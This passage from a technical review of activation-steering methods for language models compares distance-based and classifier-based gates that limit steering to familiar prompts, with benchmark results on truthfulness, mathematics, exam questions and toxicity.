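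One factor can be high while the other is low. When the model is about to answer a familiar question truthfully, s is low and g is high. For an arithmetic problem, s may well be high because nothing in the activation indicates "truthful" in the TruthfulQA sense, and then only a low g can prevent steering.

Checking alignment alone does not protect unfamiliar prompts, as results for the rival method SphericalSteer show. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes this method as rotating an activation towards the difference-of-means direction only when the activation is sufficiently aligned with the opposite direction. In the main test below, SphericalSteer cut the model's accuracy on mathematics problems to 1.0%.

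The coefficient does help on the questions that COBRAS was fitted for. When Dalili and colleagues removed it from the gated version on Llama by setting s to 1, the share of informative answers fell from 88.2% to 52.1%. The share of truthful answers rose from 74.8% to 81.5%, presumably because the model more often avoided answering. Only 34.3% of answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 43.0% for the unsteered model.

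Removing s also makes the average step longer, so Dalili and colleagues compensated by repeating the test with T cut from 0.65 to 0.556. The joint score rose to 50.4%, still well below the complete method's 63.6%. At least on Llama, then, reducing steering on already aligned activations helps beyond simply lowering the total amount of steering. In a test on Qwen without the gate, however, the best score came at κ = 0, where s is the same for every activation.

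### A simpler gate for any steering method

The nearest-neighbour gate, or kNN gate, needs no transport. It measures the angle ρ between the prompt's last-token activation and its 32nd-closest undesired example, and compares that angle with a reference radius:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+(\rho/\rho_{\text{ref}})^{\gamma}}$$

To set ρ_ref, Dalili and colleagues compute the same 32nd-neighbour distance for each undesired example within its own group and take a high quantile τ, normally 0.98. The gate multiplies the strength of whatever method it controls. For CAA, the edit becomes

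$$h\leftarrow h+g\,\alpha v$$

The exponent γ controls how abruptly the gate closes. Dalili and colleagues use γ = 200, which makes the gate almost a switch. Its value is 0.88 for an activation 1% inside the reference radius and 0.12 for an activation 1% outside. At 2%, the values are 0.98 and 0.02.

The kNN gate is a slightly softened version of the image-classifier test by Sun and colleagues, which applies a hard threshold. Both methods scale features to length 1 before measuring distance. Sun and colleagues measure distance to the classifier's whole training set, whereas the kNN gate uses only the undesired half of the contrastive data. That half is a sensible reference set because the model is likely to go wrong on prompts near its examples.

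### What the gates restored

Most of COBRAS's results on its target tasks come from runs without a gate. In the July version of the paper, ungated COBRAS cut the average toxicity score by 41% to 54% on four models. A reward model rated its answers above the unsteered ones in 52% to 60% of comparisons on UltraFeedback, a dataset for judging helpfulness. These runs tested the steering rule alone, so they provide no evidence for either gate.

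In the main test of gating, Dalili and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with four methods: CAA, SphericalSteer, COBRAS and ODESteer, which learns a formula for the log density ratio and increases that ratio in small steps. They fitted each method on half of the TruthfulQA questions, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that two judge models rate as both truthful and informative. They used GSM8K and MMLU to measure how the same steering affects performance on mathematics and exam questions.

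| Method (scores in %) | TruthfulQA, no gate | TruthfulQA, kNN gate | GSM8K, no gate | GSM8K, kNN gate | MMLU, no gate | MMLU, kNN gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0 | 58.6 | 15.8 | 48.9 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 58.2 | 20.4 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 61.7 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 63.6 | 1.3 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 61.6 |

The unsteered model scores 43.0% on TruthfulQA, 48.7% on GSM8K and 61.6% on MMLU. With the support gate at p = 0.8 instead of the kNN gate, COBRAS scores 64.8%, 48.6% and 61.6% on the same benchmarks.

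Without a gate, all four methods made the model far worse at mathematics. With SphericalSteer and COBRAS, which had the best TruthfulQA scores, the model got almost no answers right. MMLU scores fell less, probably because steering acts on every token, and a multiple-choice answer is very short while a mathematics solution needs a chain of correct steps.

The kNN gate brought all four methods' GSM8K scores back to between 47.3% and 49.5%. The test set has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and none differs clearly from the unsteered model's 48.7%. The gate lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points, but every gated method still scored at least 15 points above the unsteered model.

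The experiment mainly tests whether the gate detects unfamiliar prompts, so the recovery doesn't mean that the steered model became good at mathematics. When the gate detects such a prompt, the model answers as if it were unsteered. On MMLU, every gated version scored exactly the same as the unsteered model, as one would expect if the gate closed almost completely.

Side effects depend much less on the steering method once a gate is added. The four kNN-gated methods score almost the same on GSM8K and MMLU, though they differ by up to 5.4 points on TruthfulQA. The two gates also perform similarly with COBRAS. The support gate leads by 1.2 points on TruthfulQA and 0.9 on GSM8K, which could easily be chance.

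### How far the support gate closes on each set of prompts

The previous section's AUROCs for separating TruthfulQA from other prompts also indicate how far the support gate closes on those other prompts. If TruthfulQA prompts score like the reference prompts, the AUROC for another prompt set equals that set's average percentile r(x), because both are the probability that a random prompt from the set scores higher than a random reference prompt.

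The average gate can't exceed the gate at the average percentile, because the gate stays flat as r rises and then falls in a straight line. With p = 0.7, an average percentile of 0.978 allows an average gate of at most 0.022/0.3, or about 0.07. In the table, the TruthfulQA value is measured, and the others are approximate upper limits calculated this way.

| Prompts | Format | AUROC | Average gate |
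|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | one question | – | 0.85 |
| Natural Questions and TriviaQA | same as TruthfulQA | 0.838 and 0.899 | at most 0.54 and 0.34 |
| GSM8K | worked examples first | 0.978 | at most 0.07 |
| MMLU | worked examples first | 1.000 | about 0 |

Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, and TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, resemble TruthfulQA in subject and format, so the gate may still apply much of the steering to them. That is reasonable if truthfulness steering also helps with ordinary factual questions, but it would be a problem for a behaviour meant to be confined to the fitting data.

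### Taking the support gate away

Dalili and colleagues also removed or changed parts of COBRAS one at a time, on Llama with p = 0.7.

| Version | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Complete COBRAS | 63.6 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| No support gate | 67.6 | 0.6 | 44.4 |
| Euclidean distances | 61.5 | 15.1 | 61.6 |
| Equal weights for all examples | 62.9 | 49.7 | 61.6 |
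| No alignment coefficient | 34.3 | 48.8 | 61.6 |

The gate provides almost all the protection against lost accuracy, since only the versions without a working gate became much less accurate in mathematics. With the gate g fixed at 1, GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.5% to 0.6% and MMLU accuracy from 61.6% to 44.4%. Removing the alignment coefficient or the example weights barely changed either score.

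On TruthfulQA, gating reduces the benefit of steering roughly in proportion to how much it weakens the steering, as the formula predicts. Ungated steering improves the score by 24.6 points over the unsteered model. Gated steering improves it by 20.6 points, or 84% as much, with an average gate of 0.85 on these questions.

The drop to 15.1% on GSM8K with Euclidean distances could come from the gate or the steering rule, since the swap changed both. *GGSS* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in models that process images and text, compared Euclidean with spherical steering while keeping the gate the same. In models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the difference was within the noise. In a 12-billion-parameter model, spherical steering was significantly better, and the Euclidean version lost 6.3 points on a general test of image understanding. Llama-3.1-8B is closer in size to the smaller models,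 which weakly suggests that the gate caused the drop, though the tasks are very different.

The MMLU result fits the same explanation. Accuracy with Euclidean distances stayed at 61.6%, so the Euclidean gate apparently still closed on exam questions. It stayed open far too often on mathematics problems, even though Dalili and colleagues had recalibrated it to give full steering to the same 70% of reference prompts.

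### Small changes to the kNN gate

The kNN gate works well on Llama only within a narrow range of settings. Dalili and colleagues varied the quantile τ with k fixed at 32, then varied k with τ fixed at 0.98. Both tests used COBRAS for steering and a single random seed.

| Setting | Llama TruthfulQA (%) | Llama GSM8K (%) | Mistral TruthfulQA (%) | Mistral GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.900 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
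| τ = 0.950 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| τ = 0.980 | 65.5 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| τ = 0.995 | 69.2 | 11.6 | 59.5 | 36.4 |
| k = 128 | 68.9 | 25.9 | 49.8 | 36.3 |
| k = 256 | 69.4 | 15.1 | 52.5 | 36.3 |

On Llama, raising τ from 0.98 to 0.995 improves the TruthfulQA score by 3.7 points but lowers the GSM8K score by 35.9 points. This results from the mismatch described in the previous section. The reference radius comes from question-and-answer pairs, so the typical TruthfulQA prompt falls at the 96th percentile and the typical GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd.

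These two percentiles explain all the scores in the column. At τ = 0.90, the typical TruthfulQA prompt is outside the radius, so COBRAS hardly steers and the score stays near the unsteered 43.0%. A τ of 0.98 falls between the two sets, the only region where the gate can steer the typical TruthfulQA prompt but not the typical mathematics problem. At 0.995, the typical mathematics problem is also inside the radius, and because γ is so high, steering on it jumps from almost none to almost full.

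On Mistral, by contrast, the gate weakens steering too much. At τ = 0.95 it cancels practically all the steering, leaving the TruthfulQA score near the unsteered 36.9%, and at the default of 0.98 it still cancels most. The score reaches 59.5% at 0.995, compared with about 65% without a gate. GSM8K accuracy stays near 36% throughout. Several ungated methods substantially reduced Mistral's accuracy on this test, so the steady score suggests that the gate blocks steering on math prompts at every setting tried. Mistral could apparently use a larger radius than any in the table.

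A default value of τ that suits one model is therefore nearly useless on another. To choose τ, a developer has to check results on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. This weakens one advantage of distance-based gates, that they shouldn't need examples of unfamiliar prompts.

The support gate is easier to set than the kNN gate. Raising its coverage p from 0.6 to 0.9 on Llama reduced GSM8K accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6%, with no sudden collapse. This is because, unlike the kNN gate, it takes its percentiles from prompts and closes gradually. Setting p = 0.9 therefore gives full steering on about 90% of familiar prompts, and a small change in p makes a small change in the steering.

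The method still needs tuning. Dalili and colleagues use a coverage of 0.7 for Llama, 0.8 for Qwen and 0.9 for Mistral. At p = 0.9, steered Llama scores about five points lower than the unsteered model, which is enough to matter.

These results don't show that the support score measures familiarity better than the distance to a neighbour does, because the comparison changes the measure, the calibration data and the shape of the gate at once. Computing the kNN gate's reference radius from prompt activations and choosing a much smaller γ might remove most of the gate's sensitivity.

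### Unfamiliar task or unfamiliar format?

The GSM8K and MMLU prompts began with five worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts had none, so a gate could separate the two groups by length and layout, without information about their subject matter.

The separation is weaker for the two factual question sets, which share TruthfulQA's format. They are also closer to TruthfulQA in subject, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from format. One could test this directly by putting GSM8K problems into the TruthfulQA format, with a single question and the same instruction, and checking whether the gate still closes. One could also put worked examples before TruthfulQA questions and check whether the gate stays open.

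A gate that relies on format could make both mistakes in ordinary use. People usually ask a chatbot for help with mathematics in one short message, with no worked examples, so the gate could leave truthfulness steering on and cause an error in the calculation. It could also turn the steering off for a question about a myth at the end of a long conversation, because the prompt does not look like a single TruthfulQA question.

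The second mistake is more serious for some uses of steering than for others. Weakening truthfulness steering moves the model back towards its usual behaviour. But if the steering is meant to prevent harmful answers, unusual prompts may be the ones that need it.

The sensitivity tests also cover only two models, and the comparison of four gated methods covers only one, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every gating test used fitting data from TruthfulQA. The gate might do better or worse with a behaviour such as politeness, which can apply to almost any prompt and has no obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

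### One gate value for the whole reply

COBRAS computes the gate only at the last prompt token, so the gate can't adjust to the reply as the model generates it. Suppose a user asks whether people swallow eight spiders a year in their sleep, and the reply goes on to estimate the number from spider populations and hours of sleep. The question resembles those in TruthfulQA, so the gate opens, and it stays open during the arithmetic, which the fitting data don't cover. Some gates trained to recognise a behaviour avoid this by recomputing the steering strength at every token.

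Steering itself could also cause drift. Language models save intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. When steering changes a token's activation at one layer, the later layers save results based on the changed activation, and the model can use those results when processing every subsequent token. *Improving Activation Steering* calls this cache contamination and reports that it makes conversations less coherent from one turn to the next.

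Xenos and colleagues measured the effect over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, counting the replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept. With CAA, the share fell from 36% at the first turn to 10% at the last because the model became stuck in repetition. With their own method, it fell from 93% to 80%, although the replies came slightly closer to the concept. This second decline must therefore have come from a loss of fluency, as one would expect if the effects of steering accumulate.

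The effect of steering does not always accumulate over a long answer. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model to express less doubt, but edited its activations only at breaks between paragraphs. The effect on doubt was as strong at the end of long answers as at the beginning, and repetition decreased. To isolate the edits' effect through the cache, *VERS* ran the same text through the model with and without them. The edits greatly changed the probabilities of the tokens immediately after a steered break, about 1% of all tokens. They only slightly changed the probabilities of the other tokens, which they could affect only through the cache.

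COBRAS edits every generated token, so in this respect it is more like the methods Xenos and colleagues tested. No one has measured whether a COBRAS reply drifts out of the region where its gate allows steering. TruthfulQA answers are usually a sentence or two, which leaves little time for drift. The GSM8K solutions are longer, but the gate almost entirely suppresses steering on them.

Recomputing the gate for each token would add little computation, since comparing one activation with a few thousand stored ones takes far less than running an 8-billion-parameter model. It would need new calibration data, however, because a percentile computed from last-prompt-token activations doesn't apply to a token in the middle of an answer. In later turns of a conversation, even the last prompt token's activation depends on cached results from steered replies, so the gate's input would no longer be an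 unedited activation.

### Computing cost

Fitting COBRAS to 1,311 desired and 1,672 undesired activations takes 13 milliseconds on one A100 GPU, and fitting it to 60,000 of each takes 9.6 seconds. The table of costs between all pairs grows with the product of the group sizes. At 100,000 activations per group, the table takes up 37.3 GiB and the fit runs out of memory.

Steering takes more computation than fitting because COBRAS computes the field ten times for every token. On Llama, generating one token for each of ten prompts took 82.7 milliseconds instead of 62.5, an increase of 32%. Dalili and colleagues cut the increase to 7% by keeping a quarter of the examples and making two moves instead of ten, but this lowered the ungated TruthfulQA score from 67.5% to 65.7%. Using only the 64 nearest examples from each group did worse on both measures, with an overhead of 22% and a score of 61.6%.

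The gates account for hardly any of this computation because they run once per prompt. Plain CAA with a kNN gate needs one neighbour search at the start and one vector addition per token. On Llama, it scored 58.6% on TruthfulQA and left the model's mathematical ability intact. COBRAS's steering rule needs more computation and scores about five points higher.

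## Gates that recognise a behaviour instead of measuring distance

COBRAS weakens steering when a prompt is far from the examples used to fit the method. Many other gates use a classifier to test whether an activation is more like the unwanted behaviour or more like acceptable text. They steer only if it is more like the unwanted behaviour, and they don't check whether it is close to either group.

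### Steering only when a condition holds

The simplest gate of this kind is a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST to make a model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. CAST has an ordinary steering vector v for refusal and a second vector c for the condition "this prompt is harmful". To get c, they took 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens, and found the direction along which these averages vary most. The rule is

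$$h\leftarrow h+f\,\alpha v,\qquad f=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h,\operatorname{proj}_c h)>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. A grid search picks the layer, the threshold θ and whether to steer above or below it. On the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search settled on layer 7 and on steering when the similarity is below 0.048.

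With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of 450 new harmful prompts, up from 19.3%. Its refusal rate on 500 harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

Reversing the comparison makes CAST steer exactly the prompts it would otherwise leave unsteered. Lee and colleagues used this to restrict a model to one subject, such as health, by adding refusal whenever a prompt does not meet the health condition. The restriction also worked on kinds of request missing from the fitting data, such as gambling and malware. It worked better for subjects that differ more from the others.

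### Letting the classifier set the strength

A classifier's output can also determine how much to steer. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, do this with MERA, a method for reducing wrong answers. They train a linear probe, w·h, to predict the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct answer. MERA then makes the smallest edit that brings the predicted error down to a limit η:

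$$h\leftarrow h-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{w^\top h-\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)w$$

If the predicted error is below η, the activation stays the same. Otherwise it moves straight to the boundary where the predicted error equals η, so the size of the edit is the distance to that boundary.

MERA chooses its limit η from K candidates using a separate set of N calibration examples. It accepts a candidate only if accuracy improves by more than √(log(2K/δ)/(2N)), where δ is the tolerated chance of a false improvement, and applies no steering if none qualifies. For ten candidates, 250 examples and δ = 0.01, the required improvement is 12 percentage points. The guarantee covers only new prompts that come from the same source as the calibration examples. Vogels and colleagues note that MERA is mainly for tasks with a known correct answer.

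*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a similar threshold for honesty in free text. Its classifier learns from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake and a user asks about it. The model answers each one twice, once under instructions to be truthful and once under instructions to deflect. Let ρ be a token's position along the resulting honesty direction v̂, and m the classifier's boundary. Tokens with ρ above m stay as they are. For the others there are two possible edits:

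- **Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP)** adds (s − ρ)v̂, which moves every such token to the same position s. That position is the average for honest examples plus α standard deviations.
- **Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP)** adds 2α(m − ρ)v̂. At α = 1 this reflects the token across the boundary, so tokens just below it hardly move.

The honesty direction also worked outside the scenarios it came from. On Llama-3.3-70B, StTP raised the score on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, from 53.6% to 81.2%, and StMP raised it to 75.5%. In the deception game Among Us, steering only the two impostors raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and 80% with StMP. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on risky financial advice had lowered its MASK score to 46.2%. Steering that copy with the direction taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6%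 with StMP.

### A gate for every token and layer

MERA ties the gate to one kind of edit. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the two with DSAS, which can control any steering method. At each layer, logistic regression gives a gate

$$g(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

which estimates the probability that the activation comes from the undesired class. DSAS mixes the original activation with the steered one in the proportions 1 − g and g. For CAA this again gives h + gαv, but g now changes from token to token.

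The classifier compares undesired examples with a neutral control set, which can differ from the examples that define the wanted behaviour. In one demonstration, the team steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals. The controls were sentences of similar structure about other things, such as the scientific name of the cat. Refusals would have been a poor control set because the aim was to leave ordinary text alone, and little ordinary text looks like a refusal.

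For the main test, they trained the gates on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, because nobody had labelled which tokens made a sentence toxic, and kept five principal components. They then varied the steering strength and reported the lowest toxicity they could reach without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. LinEAS, one of the methods they gated, learns its edits at all layers jointly.

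| Toxic output (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

DSAS improved both steering methods on all three models, and CAA with DSAS beat CAST and MERA each time. But the limits on side effects may miss some damage. In the COBRAS experiments, ungated CAA barely lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy but removed most of its GSM8K accuracy. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added tests of common sense, reading and code, but not GSM8K.

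Other probe gates have given smaller gains. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. On questions where the model was wrong and uncertain, gated steering raised these admissions by 29, 25 and 17 percentage points. Ungated steering with the same side effects raised them by 25, 12 and 15 points.

A poor classifier can leave a gate open nearly all the time. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe for wrong medical answers flagged more than 93% of intermediate tokens. The best gated version got a net eight more answers right out of 300, a gain of 2.7 points that could easily be chance.

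### A gate for every neuron

Once its gate opens, DSAS adds the whole steering vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also choose which neurons to steer, meaning individual coordinates of the activation. GAPS applies two tests:

1. **Does the neuron carry the concept at all?** GAPS computes how well the neuron's value separates undesired from desired examples, as an AUROC. It keeps the neuron only if this differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above 0.61.
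2. **Does the neuron express the concept now?** GAPS fits one Gaussian to the neuron's values on undesired examples and another to its values on desired ones. It steers the neuron only if its current value is likelier under the undesired Gaussian.

The first test runs once in advance and the second at every generated token. Fereidouni and colleagues added both tests to CAST and to DSAS, with the same limits on performance loss as in the DSAS table, except that they scored MMLU by the probability of the correct option. They sampled ten continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts. On Gemma-3 4B, toxicity fell from 6.52% without steering to 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the figures were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%. They had tuned the first test's cutoff of seven on the Gemma setting, but cutoffs from five to nine all gave toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%, so tuning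 doesn't explain the gain.

They also compared the second test with a "range gate", which steers a neuron whenever its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the undesired mean. Like COBRAS's kNN gate, the range gate measures distance only to undesired examples. The Gaussian comparison did better in all eight combinations of model, task and token gate. With DSAS on Gemma, its toxicity was 1.26%, compared with 3.80% for the range gate. Where the two classes overlap, the range gate steers values that fit the desired class better, so closeness to undesired examples is a poor reason to steer there.

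### An activation that belongs to neither class

Classifier gates have the opposite weakness. Suppose an activation is a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around −1 for neutral text and around +1 for toxic text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the probability that text with activation x is toxic is 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), which has the same form as the DSAS gate.

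| Activation | Probability of "toxic" | Density among toxic text | Standard deviations from the nearer mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 20 | almost exactly 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 19 |

At +20, the ratio of the two densities is e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of "toxic", even though toxic text would practically never produce a 20. The ratio is so large only because neutral text is even less likely to produce one. Treating it as near-certainty that the text is toxic assumes that every activation comes from one of the two classes, and the activation from an arithmetic problem may come from neither.

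A DSAS gate would apply full steering at +20. MERA's edit grows with distance from the boundary, so if the boundary is at 0, MERA would move this activation by 20 and a typical toxic one by only 1. An unfamiliar activation can therefore get the strongest edit from MERA, while COBRAS would not edit it at all. MERA's edit would be useful if earlier steering had pushed the value out to 20, because it would return the value to the boundary. But on a legitimate, unusual prompt, it would erase whatever the 20 represented.

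An arithmetic problem could just as easily land at −20, where the gate would correctly close, but only by luck. Even in thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier's output depends on one direction, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to it without changing the gate. In GAPS, the two Gaussians can also have different widths. If toxic values had a standard deviation of 1.2, "toxic" would be the more likely explanation even at −20, because a wider Gaussian has more probability in both tails.

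Choosing the nearest cluster has the same problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, divide the desired and the undesired activations at each chosen attention head (a component that draws information from other tokens) into two to six clusters. They pair each undesired cluster with a desired one so that the directions between the pairs agree as closely as possible. One version of IDEEA then finds the cluster centre C closest to the current activation a,

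$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\lVert a-C\rVert$$

and steers along that cluster's direction. Some centre is always the closest. With centres at −1 and +1, an activation at 20 belongs to the second, at a distance of 19, and so does one at 1,000. IDEEA steers both at full strength.

Choosing among several directions helps on prompts that need steering. On TruthfulQA, the nearest-cluster version of IDEEA raised the combined truthfulness and informativeness score by an average of 28.5% across six models, compared with no steering. A version that picks the direction best aligned with the activation gained 34.2%, and the best competing method gained 17.4%. The other tasks (sharing money, political opinions and toxic prompts) also used only prompts where steering was wanted, so they don't test how always choosing a direction affects prompts that don't need steering, such as arithmetic problems. IDEEA already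 computes the distance to the nearest centre, so it could easily be changed to skip steering when that distance is too large.

### What neutral examples can fix

If arithmetic problems trigger a toxicity gate, the usual fix is to add some to the control set and retrain the classifier. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear classifier can usually separate the new examples from the toxic ones. Retraining fails in the one-dimensional example because no single cutoff can put −1 and +20 on one side and +1 on the other.

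The honesty experiments had no neutral examples, so the training data don't show which side of the boundary a neutral token should fall on. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a multi-agent game, reports that for Qwen3.6-27B at layer 32, honest training answers average 2.62 along the honesty direction and dishonest ones average −2.76. The boundary is at 0.001, and no training answer lies between −1.34 and 1.30.

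On Llama, tokens from ordinary tasks fell below or around the boundary, and StTP made the model less capable, while StMP preserved capability better. With the Qwen numbers, a neutral token at −0.1 would move by 2.7 under StTP at α = 0, but by only 0.2 under StMP at α = 1. StMP therefore keeps the unwanted shift small for tokens near a misplaced boundary, but not for tokens far below it.

The DSAS gates learned from only 32 neutral sentences, yet they improved the trade-off on encyclopedia text and exam questions, so a control set doesn't have to cover everything. They also need less computation than measuring distance. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a DSAS gate takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations, while comparing the activation with 1,672 stored ones takes about 14 million. Both are small next to running the model, so the saving matters mainly for gates that run at every layer.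 DSAS generated text 2% to 6% more slowly than plain CAA.

### When a distance gate adds something

A classifier with a control set is probably enough when its developer can sample the neutral inputs in advance. For example, a company whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries can train on its logs of ordinary requests. A distance gate would add little in that case, and it couldn't by itself separate a polite complaint from an abusive one if both were familiar.

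Measuring distance becomes useful when people can ask anything, since no control set includes every language, task and format. One could multiply the two gates, so that steering needs both a recognised behaviour and a familiar activation. One could also use the distance to find prompts worth adding to the control set.

A distance gate can also switch off steering that would have worked. The game Among Us is very unlike the 50 scenarios used to build the honesty direction, but steering still worked there. A strict distance gate fitted to those scenarios might have switched the steering off and allowed the impostors to lie.

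## Choosing the strength that keeps the result in the target distribution

The gates described so far set the steering strength based on the activation before the edit. In-Distribution Steering (IDS), which Vogels and colleagues published in October 2025, instead picks the largest strength at which the edited activation still resembles those that go with the wanted behaviour.

### How IDS calculates α

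To build the reference set, Vogels and colleagues run prompts through the model without steering. Prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour form the positive group, and the rest form the negative group. The steering vector v is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last prompt token. PCA, fitted to both groups together, keeps enough directions to explain 40% of the variance. A mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊ describe the positive group in this smaller space, and the threshold ε is the Mahalanobis distance that 95% of the group falls within.

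For each token and each selected layer, IDS solves

$$\alpha=\max\ \alpha'\quad\text{such that}\quad d_M\big(\text{PCA}(h+\alpha' v)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

PCA is linear, so adding αv to the activation shifts its position in the smaller space by α times a fixed vector. Let C hold the retained directions, let Σ₊ = LLᵀ, and define

$$z=L^{-1}\big(\text{PCA}(h)-\mu_+\big),\qquad w=L^{-1}C^\top v$$

Here z is the activation's rescaled offset from the target mean, and w is the change in that offset for each unit of α. The condition becomes ‖z + αw‖² ≤ ε², which expands to

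$$a\alpha^2+b\alpha+c\le 0,\qquad a=\lVert w\rVert^2,\quad b=2\,w^\top z,\quad c=\lVert z\rVert^2-\varepsilon^2$$

Because a is positive, the left side is a parabola that opens upwards, and the condition holds between its two roots. IDS takes the larger one:

$$\alpha=\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}$$

If b² − 4ac is negative, the quadratic has no real roots, so the line through h in the direction of v misses the target region. IDS then uses α = −b/(2a), the bottom of the parabola, where the line passes closest to the target mean.

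Suppose the target mean is (4,0), the variances are 1 and 4, v = (2,0) and the threshold is 2. For an activation at (0,1), z = (−4, 0.5) and w = (2,0), so a = 4, b = −16 and c = 12.25. The roots are 1.03, where the activation enters the region, and 2.97, where it leaves. IDS chooses 2.97.

| Start | Distance before | α | Result | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 4.03 | 2.97 | (5.94,1) | 2.0 |
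| (0,5) | 4.72 | 2.00 | (4,5) | 2.5 |
| (7,1) | 3.04 | −0.53 | (5.94,1) | 2.0 |
| (4,0) | 0.00 | 1.00 | (6,0) | 2.0 |

The activation at (0,5) is too high for any horizontal move to reach the region, so IDS moves it horizontally until it lines up with the mean, which still leaves it outside. The activation at (7,1) is already past the region, and the negative α moves it back. A negative α could be useful when an edit at an earlier layer has pushed an activation too far.

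### Activations that are already inside

In the last row of the table, the activation starts at the target mean, the most typical point under the Gaussian. IDS still steers it to the far edge of the region, because it chooses the largest permitted α and an activation inside the region can always move further. So when the model is about to behave as wanted, IDS makes its activation less typical of that behaviour.

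All activations on the same line parallel to v end at the same point if that line crosses the region, as the first and third rows do. IDS therefore erases an activation's original position along v. Steer-to-Target-Projection, the honesty method described earlier, also erases the original position along its direction, but it moves every activation to one fixed position, while the position IDS chooses depends on the activation's other coordinates.

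The far edge can be very far along v when PCA keeps many directions. Suppose the target group is Gaussian and PCA keeps 50 directions. The 95% threshold is then about 8.2, and a typical target activation is about 7 from the mean, with nearly all of that distance in directions other than v. IDS can push this activation until it is 4.3 standard deviations from the mean along v. The activation still passes the distance test, although fewer than one in 100,000 target activations would lie that far along v. This limit is about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 directions and 5.9 with 200.

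The limit also depends on how much of v the PCA retains. If only a tenth of v's length lies in the retained directions, w is a tenth as long and α is ten times as large. Fitting the PCA to both groups makes this case less likely.

IDS still steers on unfamiliar prompts, where the gate in COBRAS would turn steering off. An activation at (0,50) would get the same α of 2 as the one at (0,5), and would finish at a distance of 25. A user who wants arithmetic problems left unsteered would need a separate gate.

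### Which layers to steer

IDS skips layers where v separates the two groups poorly. Vogels and colleagues use each layer's steering vector as a classifier on the data it came from, and steer only if its F1 score is above 0.7. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) with recall (the share of true positives that the classifier finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

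This F1 threshold is fairly low. If the groups are equally large, a classifier that labels everything positive has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.67. If 60% of the examples are positive, the same useless classifier scores 0.75 and passes. IDS sorts prompts by what the model does naturally, so the groups are likely to be unequal unless someone balances them.

At the layers that pass, IDS recalculates α for every token from the current activation, which includes the effects of edits at earlier layers. But the reference activations all come from the last prompt token, so in a long answer IDS compares activations from the middle of a sentence with activations from the ends of prompts.

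### Tests against MERA and fixed strengths

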